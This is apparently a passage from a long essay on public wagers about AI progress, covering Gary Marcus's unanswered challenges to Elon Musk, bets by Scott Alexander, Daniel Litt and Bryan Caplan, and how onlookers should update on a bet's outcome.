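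This fits the reaction to the Policy Analysis Market. Participants in these experiments forgave people who bet to hedge a risk, and the market's backers hoped that companies doing business in the Middle East would eventually use it that way. Wyden instead described people who would simply profit from coups and assassinations.

The effect is reliable across the four experiments but not very strong. Even the most heavily blamed version of Mr Green scored below 5, the midpoint of the 1-to-9 scale. He was also a stranger in a short story, with a professional investor's motives. By contrast, Martin Rees, who bet on a biological catastrophe, said publicly that he hoped to lose. The $400 at stake was going to charity, so it gave him no plausible reason to want a million casualties. Inbar and colleagues didn't test small stakes, charitable winnings or a bettor's statement of what he wanted, so it's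 uncertain how much these precautions help.

In their results, onlookers think better of bettors who would lose from the event anyway, such as a programmer who bets that AI will replace programmers. But such a bet works as insurance, as Hawking's bet on black holes did, so its odds are poorer evidence of what the bettor believes.

### An offer costs less than a bet

Mr Green's judges rated his action and his character, but they did not say whether his investment made them think an earthquake more likely, so the experiments don't show whether betting persuades anyone. *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* includes an email in which Michael Vassar, who bet against AI winning the Mathematical Olympiad gold medal, asks how to turn winning such bets "into people actually updating". The bet had a stake, a judge and terms similar to those of a public Metaculus question, but Vassar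 evidently didn't expect the result to change many minds by itself.

An offer nobody has accepted should persuade even less. Suppose a challenger offers an even bet of $1 million against a forecast they privately think is 60% likely to come true. If the other side accepts, the challenger expects to lose $200,000. If the chance of acceptance is only 7%, the expected loss from making the offer is $14,000, and the challenger may get headlines in return. A bluffer pays Tabarrok's tax only if somebody takes the bet, and so can reduce the expected tax by challenging a person known never to answer.

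### The offers to Elon Musk

The AI sceptic Gary Marcus has challenged Musk repeatedly, starting in late May 2022, when Musk wrote that he would be surprised if there were no AGI by 2029. Marcus drafted a $100,000 bet. He and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, chose five tasks, and AI would have to do at least three for Musk to win. Four of the tasks, involving films, novels, long programs and mathematical proofs, reappeared in Marcus's later bet with Miles Brundage. The fifth was to work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen.

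Vivek Wadhwa, a technology writer, matched the stake, and within hours other experts had raised the total to $500,000. Wadhwa and Marcus recount that Kevin Kelly offered to host the bet on the Long Bets website alongside Kurzweil's bet on the Turing test, and that the World Summit AI conference offered to host a debate. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel thought that passing the tests would be real progress. In VentureBeat's *Elon Musk weighed in on artificial general intelligence*, Marcus said it would be "terrific fun" if Musk responded, but Musk didn't.

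In April 2024 Musk told Nicolai Tangen, the head of Norway's sovereign wealth fund, that AI would probably be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025 (Morris, 2024, *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*). Marcus answered with an open letter, *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*. He had offered to bet $1 million, and an investor, Damion Hankejh, had proposed raising the stake to $10 million. The *Wall Street Journal* asked Musk's staff about the bet and got no reply.

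| Date | Musk's forecast | Offer |
|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | He would be surprised if there were no AGI by 2029 | $100,000, which others raised to $500,000 |
| April 2024 | AI smarter than any one human, probably around the end of 2025 | $1 million, which Hankejh proposed raising to $10 million |
| October 2024 | AI able to do anything a human can, possibly within a year or two | The $1 million offer again |
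| August 2026 | AI able to do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027 | $1 million |

Marcus repeated the offer in October 2024, in remarks that Mind Matters quotes. In September 2026 he wrote that Musk had not responded to either million-dollar offer, the 2024 one or the new one.

### What Musk's silence shows

Wadhwa and Marcus argued in 2022 that Musk should take the bet if he believed what he said, and otherwise admit that his forecasts were hunches. Marcus was blunter in *Did GoogleAI Just Snooker One of Silicon Valley's Sharpest Minds?*, where he wrote that Musk "didn't have the guts to accept, which tells you a lot". The Next Web ran the headline *Why is Elon Musk too chicken to take a measly $500K bet* (2022). All three used Kant's inference, treating a refusal to bet as a sign of weak conviction.

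How much silence shows depends on how likely it was anyway. After the 2024 offer, a reader of Marcus's newsletter set up a prediction market on whether Musk would accept. Marcus, in *Superhuman AGI is not nigh*, reports that 93%, including himself, thought he wouldn't. Treat that as the probability of silence, and let *D* be the claim that Musk did not believe his own forecast. Bayes' rule gives

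*P*(*D* | silence) = *P*(silence | *D*) × *P*(*D*) / *P*(silence) ≤ *P*(*D*) / 0.93

because *P*(silence | *D*) can't be more than 1. An onlooker who thought it 50% likely that Musk was bluffing should end up at no more than 54%. If almost everyone expects someone to ignore a challenge, they can't learn much when he does.

A sincere believer could have reasons to stay silent. Winning $500,000 would matter little to someone as rich as Musk, and he would have to negotiate terms and then follow the bet for years. If he had used Kelly's website, the winnings would have gone to charity. Accepting would also have given a critic publicity and encouraged many more people to challenge him.

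Another reason is that the forecast may not have justified the bet. In April 2024 Musk called his date a guess and said "probably". If someone's best guess for an arrival date is the end of 2025, and they think earlier and later are equally likely, they see a 50% chance of arrival by then. They would expect to gain nothing from an even bet on that deadline, so they could sincerely believe the forecast and still have no reason to bet.

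Musk could also have objected to the terms. The 2022 bet included a cooking task that requires a robot, although AI could have passed without it. The 2024 letter quoted Musk's words and asked whether he would take the bet, but it set no test. Marcus later said he took those words to mean that AI would have to do any intellectual work that any human can, so he and Hankejh could win by finding a single exception. He listed 14 things he doubted AI would manage by the deadline. Half of them need a vehicle or a body, including babysitting, cleaning houses and riding a mountain bike through a forest, which few people would call intellectual work.

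Marcus admitted that, on that reading, he wouldn't have taken the bet in Musk's place either. This undermines the argument from Musk's silence, because refusing a bet that a sensible person would refuse isn't evidence of cowardice. The refusal may still be evidence that Musk had overstated his case, but readers could see that from the forecast itself.

Marcus could have made the silence more informative by offering longer odds. He called the claim "almost certain to be untrue", but an even bet requires only that he think it less than 50% likely. At 20:1, he would have risked $1 million against $50,000, and would still have expected to gain if he thought the claim had less than about a 5% chance of coming true. Someone who gave the claim a 50% chance would have expected to gain $475,000 by taking the other side. Refusing that bet would have been harder to reconcile with sincere belief in the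 claim, although $475,000 is also a small sum to Musk.

One reported bet suggests that Musk doesn't find such sums too trivial to bother with. *Elon Musk bet me $1 million* (Nolan, 2025) reports the writer Sam Harris's claim that Musk bet him $1 million that the United States would not see 35,000 Covid-19 cases, then turned on him when it did. If Harris is right, Musk has no objection to betting in principle. But losing the bet and the friendship might also have led him to stop betting, and his challengers would have to wonder whether he would pay.

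Musk's silence in 2026 deserves slightly more weight than the earlier ones. He had said without qualification that AI "will be able to do anything digital" at a superhuman level by the end of the next year. He excluded tasks that involve physical objects, which removes half of Marcus's earlier list. If he meant this literally, he should have been happy to bet at even odds. The most likely explanation is still that he ignores such challenges, and the next most likely is that he was exaggerating, but neither would show that he expects slow progress.

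### Keeping score afterwards

A forecaster who never bets can quietly change the predicted date. Musk told a Google employee in May 2024 that AGI would come "next year". By late 2025, he thought it might come as soon as 2026, as Gizmodo reported with some amusement in *Elon Musk Predicts AGI by 2026* (2025). In January 2026 he told an audience at Davos that AI might be smarter than any human by the end of that year, and no later than the following one (Euronews, 2026). His August forecast for the end of 2027 matches the latest date he gave in January, so his predicted date moved later between 2024 and 2026 but not during 2026.

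Marcus blames journalists for letting Musk do this. He complains that they usually report such predictions without checking the record. The only two exceptions he names are an interview with Musk by the editor of the *Economist* and one with OpenAI's Sam Altman by Ronan Farrow in the *New Yorker*. To make the point, he began his September post with Musk's "bold new prediction" and then revealed that the quotation came from 2024. He could do this because Musk had given a date. Even a challenge that nobody accepts can give the challenger a reason to save the exact words of a prediction and check them later.

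Musk's oldest forecast, AGI by 2029, looks better on the same record. In 2022 The Next Web suggested that it might be his most ridiculous prediction yet. AI has since made a lot of progress on one task from that year's bet, turning mathematical proofs into a form that computers can check. Asher (2026) recalls in *Formalize everything, now!* that in late 2024 doing this for one serious theorem took people years. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard had just received a five-year grant of about £934,000 to do it for Fermat's Last Theorem, and planned only to reduce the proof to results already known in the 1980s. In September 2026 an AI system formalised the theorem. The 2022 terms asked for "arbitrary proofs", which is broader than one theorem. But if Musk had accepted the bet, AI would now be close to completing one of the three tasks he needed to win, with more than two years left to complete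 two of the other four.

Onlookers who took his silence in 2022 as a sign that the forecast was worthless made two mistakes. They inferred from weak evidence that he didn't believe it, and they counted his presumed disbelief against the forecast, even though a person can make a claim carelessly, refuse to bet on it, and still turn out to be right.

Marcus's reputation should be judged with the same care. He ends his 2024 post by saying that nearly all his predictions about the limits of neural networks since 2001 have held true. This is his own count, as is his claim in September that AI had solved approximately none of the tasks in his bet with Brundage. Musk's forecast for the end of 2025 was so extreme that anyone who doubted it would have been right. Doubting Musk's 2029 forecast was much riskier, and it should count for more when people judge Marcus.

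### Showmanship, wealth and caution

Challenging a celebrity to a bet in an open letter is partly showmanship. Marcus's newsletter post on the 2022 bet had close to 10,000 views within a couple of hours. But a bet meant to hold someone to a public claim needs an audience, so publicity isn't a fault in itself. It is better to judge an offer by whether the other person could accept it as written. The 2022 bet came with five tasks and a pass mark, so Musk could have accepted or asked for changes. The 2024 open letter offered a large sum but no way to decide who had won, which makes it closer to a stunt.

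A large stake can put people off. During a live debate in his campaign for the Republican presidential nomination, Mitt Romney offered to bet his rival Rick Perry $10,000. A reader commenting on a 2015 Econlib post by Bryan Caplan recalled that Romney took a lot of criticism, partly because offering such a large bet on the spur of the moment drew attention to his wealth. The reader also thought that many people, perhaps most, find it gauche to bet on public questions.

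The charge that betting favours the rich is harder to dismiss. A wealthy person can make a challenge that an ordinary opponent can't afford to accept, then treat the refusal as a win. Another reader of Caplan's post disliked bets in which the opponent holds the money for years when it could have been earning a return, a cost that falls hardest on people with little to spare. But the sums don't have to be large. Tamay Besiroglu staked $250 against Daniel Litt, and people discussed that bet as seriously as many bigger ones. The bettors can also choose stakes that are a similar share of their wealth, with the richer person giving longer odds if necessary. It also helps if challengers pool their money, as they did in 2022, when Marcus offered a fifth of the final $500,000 and his supporters put up the rest.

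Caplan's post shows how public betting could silence cautious people. He imagines a "Betting Norm" under which any public figure who refuses to bet large sums on their literal statements instantly becomes a laughing stock. He expects this to end political hyperbole. A hawk who now promises that an invasion will prevent bloody chaos would have to say something like "Invading reduces the risk of disaster from 54% to 52%", which would inspire nobody.

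One of his readers thought the norm would discipline intellectually honest people but not most others. Another pointed out that a politician can avoid it by describing a frightening possibility without calling it likely, or by making claims that nobody could measure, such as that a law will create more jobs than there would have been without it. The person who proposes a bet then has to pick at the wording and looks pedantic. So the norm might punish people who make clear forecasts and reward those who learn to avoid them.

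It would also mean mocking people with good reasons to refuse, including anyone whose employer disapproves of betting, as Silver's did. A bet also can't test the modest hawk's claim, because a single invasion will look much the same whether the risk was 54% or 52%. Under a fairer norm, publishing a probability would be an adequate answer to a challenge. People who think an event is 30% likely could say so, and could also bet on it if someone offered suitable odds.

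People who make cautious claims may still be willing to bet on them. One of Caplan's readers used the phrase "I'll bet" in a remark about immigration to Europe that had three qualifiers and no timetable, and a stranger proposed an actual wager. On reflection the reader was willing, because the claim was so heavily qualified that it would be almost impossible to lose. The stranger lost interest when the reader asked him to spell out what he disagreed with.

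## Settling the bet and admitting a loss

Musk never accepted any of the bets, so he never had to pay Marcus. People who do bet eventually have to agree on who won, and then the loser has to admit it. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, made this harder for himself by claiming victory too early. The mathematician Daniel Litt conceded before he had to. Bryan Caplan changed his mind within three months but kept his bet open, and the writer Kirkpatrick Sale rejected the ruling of a judge he had agreed to.

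### Five pictures and a premature claim

In June 2022, OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 could draw attractive pictures but often muddled the parts of a description. When Alexander asked for a red sphere on a blue cube, with a yellow pyramid beside it and a green table underneath, he got the right shapes and colours in the wrong places. DALL-E 2 lacked *compositionality*, which here means the ability to build a whole correctly from its parts. Alexander guessed that a slightly better language model would fix most of these failures, perhaps within months. A commenter called Vitor thought they showed that the program had no internal model of the world. Vitor wrote that truly solving the problem seemed "AI-complete", or about as hard as building general intelligence, and offered to bet on it.

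As Alexander recounts in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (2025), they agreed to give five descriptions to the best image generator available on 1 June 2025:

- in stained glass, a woman in a library, and on her shoulder a raven with a key in its beak
- in oils, a man in a factory who is looking at a cat in a top hat
- as digital art, a child crossing a desert on a llama that has a bell on its tail
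- as a 3D render, an astronaut in space holding a fox that is wearing lipstick
- in pixel art, a farmer inside a cathedral with a red basketball in his hands

The generator would draw ten pictures for each description. Alexander would win if at least one picture was right "in every particular" for at least three of the five descriptions. The loser would pay $100, and Gwern, the writer who studied Long Bets, would settle any disagreement.

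Having ten tries makes the test much easier than "every particular" suggests. If *q* is the chance that a single picture is right, the chance that at least one of ten is right is

1 − (1 − *q*)¹⁰

At *q* = 10%, that is 65%. A generator that did equally well on all five descriptions would then pass the test about 77% of the time. Alexander would have an even chance of winning with a generator that got only one picture in fifteen right.

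In *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, Alexander announced that he had won, crediting Google's Imagen with the cat, the llama and the basketball. He judged another Google model, PARTI, strictly. It got two descriptions right, but he didn't count a third because it was right only in the eleventh picture. He judged Imagen more generously. Imagen didn't generate people, so he had asked for robots instead, and he accepted a robot in a little hat as a farmer because the substitution had made farmers harder to draw. Yet he had rejected a DALL-E 2 picture because the farmer was standing in front of the cathedral and not in it.

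Many of Alexander's readers disagreed. Edwin Chen, whose company Surge AI supplies human raters to AI developers, had ten of them check each picture. The company reports that nine accepted the best picture of the cat, but they split evenly on the best llama, whose "bell" looked more like a globe. None accepted the farmer. Surge AI also showed people the pictures and asked them to guess the descriptions. Nobody mentioned a farmer, a cathedral or a bell on a tail. This was a good check on Alexander's judgment, because he knew what each picture was meant to show and had bet money on the result. The raters also noticed that the terms were ambiguous, since the top hat could belong to the man instead of the cat.

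Alexander withdrew his claim and agreed to wait for the deadline. The table shows how many of the five descriptions each generator got right.

| Date | Generator | Score | Who scored it |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 3 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 1 | Chen's raters |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 | Chen's raters |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 | Alexander |
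| June 2025 | ChatGPT 4o | 5 | Alexander, and Gwern agreed |

The January 2024 score angered people on prediction markets, who had given a 62% chance that Chen would declare the bet won by the end of 2023. One of them called him an asshole. In December 2024 Alexander again thought a generator had reached three, but he couldn't get hold of Chen to confirm it, and this time he didn't announce a victory. Six months later ChatGPT 4o drew all five correctly on the first attempt. Gwern ruled that Alexander had "clearly won", and accepted a slightly off-colour basketball as red because the whole picture had a yellow tint.

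Alexander now thinks the raters were right to reject the earlier pictures, because those generators were "blundering about" and got some details right by coincidence. One would expect such coincidences in a test that allows ten tries. His second claim was convincing because the result was far above the threshold and someone with no money on the bet had agreed. In 2022 he had relied on close calls, all of which he decided in his own favour.

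### Did the pictures show a general ability?

Alexander began his 2025 post by describing the bet as one on whether AI would "master image compositionality". Marcus, in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, agreed that Alexander had won the bet but denied that AI had mastered compositionality. He accused Alexander of a "motte and bailey", which means proving a modest claim and then treating a much bolder one as proved.

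Marcus had stayed out of the bet in 2022 because he thought it was stupid. The five descriptions had been public for three years, so developers could have trained their models on them or on many similar ones. He also spent a few minutes looking for new failures and found plenty. He asked 4o to draw five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a bear with three heads and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels. It failed four times in a row, once drawing the person with two arms, the bear with two heads and the bicycle with a wheel. Marcus proposed a new bet to Alexander, predicting that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

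Alexander had himself reported that 4o got some details wrong when he asked for a fox in lipstick with a basketball under its arm, a newspaper with a particular headline, and a raven on its shoulder holding a key. He compared this to a person trying to keep a long instruction in mind after hearing it once, though he admitted he couldn't prove the comparison was correct. His main argument was that people keep naming things AI can't do without "real understanding", and then AI does them by getting better at matching patterns. In his view, what we call real understanding is matching patterns as deep as the ones people can match.

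Marcus is right to object to the word "master". Alexander had been more careful in 2022, when he wrote that he wasn't claiming Imagen had fully mastered compositionality. But the bet was with Vitor, who thought solving the problem would take something close to general intelligence, while Alexander thought ordinary improvements would be enough. Going from none of the five to all of them in three years is good evidence for Alexander's side, unless the model had learned the test.

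One of Marcus's own trials makes that explanation less likely. He reports that 4o correctly drew a scientist in a nightclub balancing a red basketball on a blue frisbee. That description was much like the five in the bet but was not one of them. Alexander and Vitor could have settled the matter better by asking Gwern to write new descriptions of similar difficulty on the day of the test.

### Litt rules against himself

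The bet between Litt and Tamay Besiroglu began in March 2025 with a joke mocking exaggerated claims about AI on social media. Litt wrote that AI would smell flowers for people better than they ever could, and would "be the flower too". In the discussion that followed, he said AI would probably do high-quality mathematical research within a couple of decades. Besiroglu thought it would happen sooner and proposed a bet, and Litt gave him 3:1 odds.

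Besiroglu would win if AI could write number theory papers fit for the *Annals of Mathematics* by March 2030. Under the terms Besiroglu posted on Manifold, the AI could use $100,000 of computing per paper but receive no detailed mathematical guidance. It had to do original research, not just produce papers that looked like research. Litt would decide whether the AI had succeeded.

Making Litt the judge looks like a mistake, since he would lose $750 by ruling against himself. He said he would lean towards giving Besiroglu the win if the result was unclear, which was generous, but Besiroglu had only his word for it. Litt also foresaw a problem with the terms. The bet was meant to stand in for a larger question, whether the best models were better than top mathematicians at doing research. He wasn't sure how he would rule if the models could write great papers in some parts of number theory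 but not in others, and he hoped the outcome would be clearer than that.

In February 2026, Litt published a statement saying that he now expected to lose. In the part that Marginal Revolution quotes, he says he had misjudged both what existing models could do and what later ones would be able to do. He thought this was clearer from the mood of his earlier comments than from their wording, which was mostly cautious. Few forecasters admit that they can hedge every sentence and still give readers the impression that there is nothing to worry about.

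On 1 August 2026, OpenAI announced that its new model, Astra, had produced significant results on ten open problems in mathematics. Litt conceded within days, with more than three and a half years left on the bet. He told Be Giant that AI still hadn't met the terms but that he expected it to do so very soon.

Part of his mistake was about speed. He had also expected AI to do mathematics in a more human way, so that a model able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them. Instead, the models did excellent work in what he called "a fairly small sliver" of what mathematicians do.

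He explained that this had surprised him because he had thought the models lacked important abilities. In 2025 they already seemed to know everything, and a person with that much knowledge would almost certainly be doing very good mathematics, but the models weren't. Some of the missing abilities turned out to be much easier to add than he had expected, and the models could do without others because they were so far beyond people in other ways.

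Litt would have liked to win the money, but he thought it was probably better for science that he lost. He was excited to see some "cool math", and he thought AI might start a period of remarkable growth in the subject. He thought someone still had to read the results OpenAI had just released, and only academic mathematicians could. He also expected difficulties as the field changed, and saw some danger if universities and funders didn't adapt. Losing gracefully was probably easier for him because the AI that cost him $750 might also make his own field more productive, and it may be harder for people whose jobs are at risk.

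Litt conceded the bet but still thought AI couldn't do everything a mathematician does. In a September 2026 discussion, *Daniel Litt* (Li and Litt, 2026), he argued that solving problems is only part of mathematics, and that AI still struggled with intuition, building theories and choosing the right questions. This is close to the uneven result he had worried about when he made the bet. By conceding, he avoided having to decide whether success in a small part of mathematics met the terms.

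### Caplan changes his mind but keeps the bet

In early 2023, Alex Tabarrok told Caplan that AI could already beat most of their economics students. Caplan tested this by giving ChatGPT his latest labour economics midterm, and it scored 31 out of 100, a D. In *AI Bet!*, Caplan wrote that at least 95% of new technologies greatly overpromise and underdeliver, and that the enthusiasm for AI looked to him like "mass hysteria".

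Matthew Barnett thought Caplan was drawing the wrong conclusion. To him, a D was amazing progress, because ten years earlier computers could barely make sense of simple sentences. In *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, he quotes Scott Aaronson, who compares this kind of reaction to calling a chess-playing horse unimpressive because it wins only three games out of ten. Barnett challenged Caplan to a bet. By then, Caplan had won 24 bets in a row.

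By 30 January 2029, Caplan will give his six most recent midterms to an AI that Barnett chooses, and mark its answers as he would a student's. If it gets an A on at least five, Barnett wins $500. Otherwise Caplan wins $500, which Barnett paid him in advance. Caplan is marking exams he has bet on, much as Litt was going to judge papers. But Barnett can appeal to Tabarrok, who can throw out an exam that was flawed or unfairly marked and replace it with an older one. Tabarrok is Caplan's colleague, but he had been more impressed by AI from the start.

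OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and one of Caplan's readers gave it the exam that ChatGPT had nearly failed. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan gave it 73 points, when 60 was enough for an A. Only three of his students had done better. "Base rates have clearly failed me," he wrote. Barnett ran the same exam and scored GPT-4's answers at 66 points. GPT-4 got one question about education wrong in the reader's run but right in Barnett's, so luck could still matter in a close case.

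Caplan first suspected that his own blog post, which included the answers, was in GPT-4's training data. Marcus later had the same worry about Alexander's pictures. Friends assured Caplan that it wasn't, but he checked anyway by giving GPT-4 the first exam he had set for a new course. It got the highest score in the class. In *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan called GPT-4 "the real deal" and compared himself to the apostle Thomas, who wouldn't believe in the resurrection until he had touched the wounds. The bet didn't require this second exam, which was a much better test of general ability than the first.

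Caplan had thought that by 2029 an AI might get about as many As as Bs. If each exam were a coin toss between the two, Barnett's chance of winning, which required at least five As in six exams, would be 7/64, or about 11%. Three months later, after GPT-4's first A, Caplan put his own chance of winning at a similar 10–15%, and only "via luck".

Caplan said he wasn't conceding, because he still had that small chance, and added that inflation kept reducing the real value of what he might have to repay. Neither man seems to have announced a settlement since, and the bet formally runs until 2029. An undated Manifold listing puts Caplan's chance of winning at 7%.

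Calling him a bad loser for this would be unfair, because he had already publicly admitted he was wrong about the technology, which is what most readers wanted to know, and published his lowered estimate of his chance of winning. The $500 is now between him and Barnett.

### A verdict the loser rejected

In 1995, Kirkpatrick Sale published a history of the Luddites, the English workers who smashed machines in the early nineteenth century. In it, he argued that societies and ecosystems could not withstand the harm modern technology caused for more than a few decades. Kevin Kelly, then executive editor of *Wired*, interviewed him and pressed him to say exactly how and when civilisation would collapse.

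Sale had never thought about a date. In CounterPunch's *2020* (2019), he recalls that he "blurted out" 2020 because it reminded him of eyesight and seemed far away. He also made up his predictions on the spot: an economic collapse that made the dollar worthless, a revolt of the poor within and between countries, and environmental disasters that left places like Australia and Africa unliveable. Kelly pulled out a cheque for $1,000. That was about all Sale had in his bank account, but he wrote a cheque too, reasoning that nobody would be collecting in 2020 if he was right, and that the dollar wouldn't be worth much by then if he was wrong. Both men said they hoped Kelly would win.

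According to Elon University's record, Kelly bet that in 2020 "we're not even close to the kind of disaster you describe". He summarised that disaster as a "convergence" of three things: the collapse of the world's currencies, serious fighting between rich and poor, and large environmental disasters. William Patrick, who had edited books by both men, held the cheques. As 2020 approached, Kelly found his win less obvious than he had expected, and the two men agreed to let Patrick decide at the end of the year.

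Kelly (2021), in *Concluding our 25-year Bet*, prints Patrick's decision. Patrick said he had to work closely from the exact words, and he scored the three disasters separately. He gave Sale the environment, citing fires, floods, melting ice and the warmest year on record. He gave Kelly the economy, because the main currencies were sound and American shares had just reached a new high. He called the war between rich and poor a toss-up with an edge to Sale, since there was plenty of unrest but also a rising middle class in Asia. Sale needed all three because the terms described a convergence, so Kelly won, though Patrick called it "a squeaker, and not much cause for celebration".

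The reasoning is sound except for its handling of the word "close". Kelly had bet that the world would not even be *close* to such a convergence, so Sale didn't need all three disasters to have happened to win. His best argument would have been that one and a half disasters out of three is close. That is hard to accept because he had predicted an economic disaster many times worse than the Depression, and nothing like it had happened, even in a pandemic.

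Kelly admitted that "close" was a poor choice of word and completely arbitrary. In his written defence to Patrick, he asked instead whether the world was "in the full collapse right now", an easier question for him than the one he had bet on. He granted that Sale's environmental prediction was half true, mainly because of Covid-19, but argued that the response to the virus showed how well civilisation worked. If collapse was just about to arrive, he added, that was "a different bet". He offered to make that bet too, double or nothing, for 2045, but Sale declined.

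Sale refused to accept Patrick's decision and at first didn't pay. He reportedly relented about a year later and agreed to pay $2,000. His 2019 article suggests why he found the decision hard to accept. He was looking for a publisher for a book about how close the world had come to his prediction, and he had collected evidence on heat, wars, failing states and debt. He admitted that "the collapse hasn't come yet" and defended a much weaker claim than the one he had bet on, that it "certainly does not seem impossible".

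Kelly and Sale sensibly used a judge they both knew, who held both cheques and explained his decision in writing. But a 25-year-old cheque is little more than a promise, and no judge can make someone feel that they have lost. It would have helped to ask Sale in 1995 what the world would have to look like in 2020 for him to pay. He might have noticed that he was imagining either an unmistakable catastrophe or an obviously healthy world, and had no plan for anything in between.

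### Concede now or wait

A bettor who concedes early gives up whatever chance of winning is left. If that chance is *w*, and the bettor would win *T* or lose *S*, conceding costs them on average

*w*(*S* + *T*)

Litt stood to win $250 or lose $750. If he still had a 5% chance of winning, conceding early cost him $50 in expectation. If Caplan loses, he will presumably have to return Barnett's $500 and pay another $500, so with a 10–15% chance of winning, conceding in March 2023 would have cost him $100 to $150 in expectation. For Brundage, with $22,000 in total at stake, a remaining 10% chance would be worth $2,200. We can reasonably admire people who concede early over small sums without expecting the same of those who have bet a lot.

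When someone concedes early, onlookers learn sooner that an informed person has changed their mind. Conceding early can also prevent an argument about wording, as it did for Litt, but then nobody may ever run the test. Litt conceded because he expected AI to meet the terms soon, and his earlier forecast had been wrong. Still, an early concession like Litt's, which went against his financial interest, deserves far more trust than an early claim of victory like Alexander's, which served his.

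Litt and Caplan both took a middle course for a while, publishing their new expectations but leaving their bets open. This gives onlookers nearly all the information a concession would, and the bettor loses only some pride. It seems the best default when the deadline is years away and the result isn't yet certain.

### Losing the bet and being wrong

The loser owes the winner the money and a plain statement that they lost. The commentator Mark Steyn lost a bet with Caplan that Britain would officially leave the European Union before 2020. Britain left on 31 January 2020, a month too late. Steyn wrote that Caplan was "quite right", although Steyn could have made a better case than most losers that events had proved him right. In *Steyn on Our EU Bet*, Caplan praises him for avoiding any hint of "I really won" or "This proves nothing".

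Some losers also explain their thinking. Cole, who lost a bet about AI progress to an opponent named Daniel, asked for payment details and then said that very short timelines now seemed more likely than not, and that Cole was moving to research that would produce results sooner. Cole added that the bet wasn't the only reason for this change, and that some earlier predictions about language models were probably wrong while others had held up. Such explanations are much more useful than the payment, because only the loser can say which part of their reasoning failed. For the same reason, Litt's account of the abilities he thought AI would need is more useful than a $750 payment alone would have been.

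An explanation for a loss can also become an excuse. Ecosophia's *Not the Monthly Post* argues that Sale had a strong case that industrial society can't expand for ever, and that his crucial mistake was to believe it would collapse soon. That may be a fair account of his mistake, but it doesn't make his claim right. Although Sale picked the year on impulse, his book had already said that the world could take only a few more decades of industrial society, and 25 years is a reasonable test of that. He was wrong about the timing he had chosen in print, whatever happens to industrial society later.

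Litt is more justified in saying that he lost the bet but was only partly wrong. He says that AI is still weak at much of mathematics, and he raised that possibility publicly in 2025, before he lost. Anyone making a bet can do the same by writing down at the start which parts of their view they would still hold if they lost.

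## Working out what the result shows

Litt could say which of his ideas about AI had failed, because he knew why he had made the bet. Onlookers usually know only who won and what odds or credences the two sides gave. They can use Bayes' rule to work out how much this should change their minds, and a single bet should usually change them only a little.

### One medal, one bit

Imagine an onlooker in early 2022 who trusts Christiano and Yudkowsky equally on how AI will do at the Mathematical Olympiad. Christiano's credence in a gold medal by 2025 is 8%, and the onlooker again takes Yudkowsky's as exactly 16%. After the result, the onlooker compares the two men by multiplying the odds by a ratio:

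new odds = old odds × (probability Yudkowsky gave to what happened) / (probability Christiano gave to it)

If an AI wins gold, the ratio is 0.16/0.08, or 2. The odds that Yudkowsky has the better view go from 1:1 to 2:1, so the onlooker's credence in him rises from 50% to 67%. Doubling the odds takes one *bit* of evidence. If no AI wins gold, the ratio favours Christiano but is only 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1. That is 0.13 bits, and the onlooker's credence in Christiano rises from 50% to 52%.

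A gold counts for much more than no gold because neither man expected one. Christiano would need seven or eight separate questions like this to go his way to make up for one gold. This is fair to him, since at 8% he expects to win more than eleven of them for each one he loses.

Betting leads to the same figures. Suppose each man has $1,000 and stakes the share of his money that makes it grow fastest in the long run, which gamblers call Kelly betting. If a contract that pays $1 is priced at 12 cents, Yudkowsky stakes about $45 and Christiano about $333. After a gold, Yudkowsky has $1,333 and Christiano has $667, a ratio of two to one. Without one, Yudkowsky has $955 and Christiano has $1,045, a ratio of about 1.1 to one in Christiano's favour.

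A forecaster who wants more credit for being right has to risk losing more for being wrong. Christiano suspected that Yudkowsky would want more than a doubling of his odds if an AI won gold, and said that in that case Yudkowsky should publish a higher number. If Yudkowsky had said 50%, a gold would have multiplied his odds by 6.25, or 2.6 bits, but he would have lost 0.88 bits instead of 0.13 if no AI won one.

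Losing to one opponent also doesn't mean that a forecaster did badly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers a 2022 tournament with 169 participants, including subject experts and *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. The superforecasters gave the Olympiad gold a 2.3% chance and the experts gave it 8.6%. So the medal halved Christiano's odds against Yudkowsky but multiplied his odds against the superforecasters by about 3.5.

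### The forecast and the theory behind it

The factor of two compares two people's probabilities for one event. Judging whether AI progress will be gradual or abrupt requires a different ratio, the probability of a gold if progress is abrupt divided by its probability if progress is gradual. The two men's forecasts also depended on whether any company would make a serious attempt and whether the problems would suit a machine. Suppose a gold had a 12% chance if progress is abrupt and a 10% chance if it is gradual. A gold would then provide about a quarter of a bit of evidence for abrupt progress, and someone undecided between the theories would raise their probability of abrupt progress from 50% to about 55%.

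Nobody can work out this second ratio from the odds of a bet. Christiano's figures for an abrupt takeoff, 30% before a gold and 50% after one, imply a ratio of 7 to 3. That is more than the factor of two between the forecasts, because he would have taken a gold as a sign that his whole picture of AI progress needed revising. Another reader could reasonably choose a ratio close to 1.

Christiano first wrote that after a gold, people who had given him and Yudkowsky equal weight should give Yudkowsky twice as much. A reader objected that this was far too much, since neither man had put great effort into the question. Christiano largely agreed, and added that it would be reasonable not to update much either way.

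Two recent studies suggest that people's accuracy on short-term forecasts has little to do with their long-term views. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers 421 people who made forecasts for 2025. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and they did about as well as those who expected this later. In the 2022 tournament, 38 of the 172 questions now have answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on them with their estimates of the risks to humanity by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero. Longer-term questions may separate the two camps better, but so far, someone's success at predicting next year's AI is little reason to put more trust in their forecasts for the end of the century.

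### Simon, Ehrlich and the price of metals

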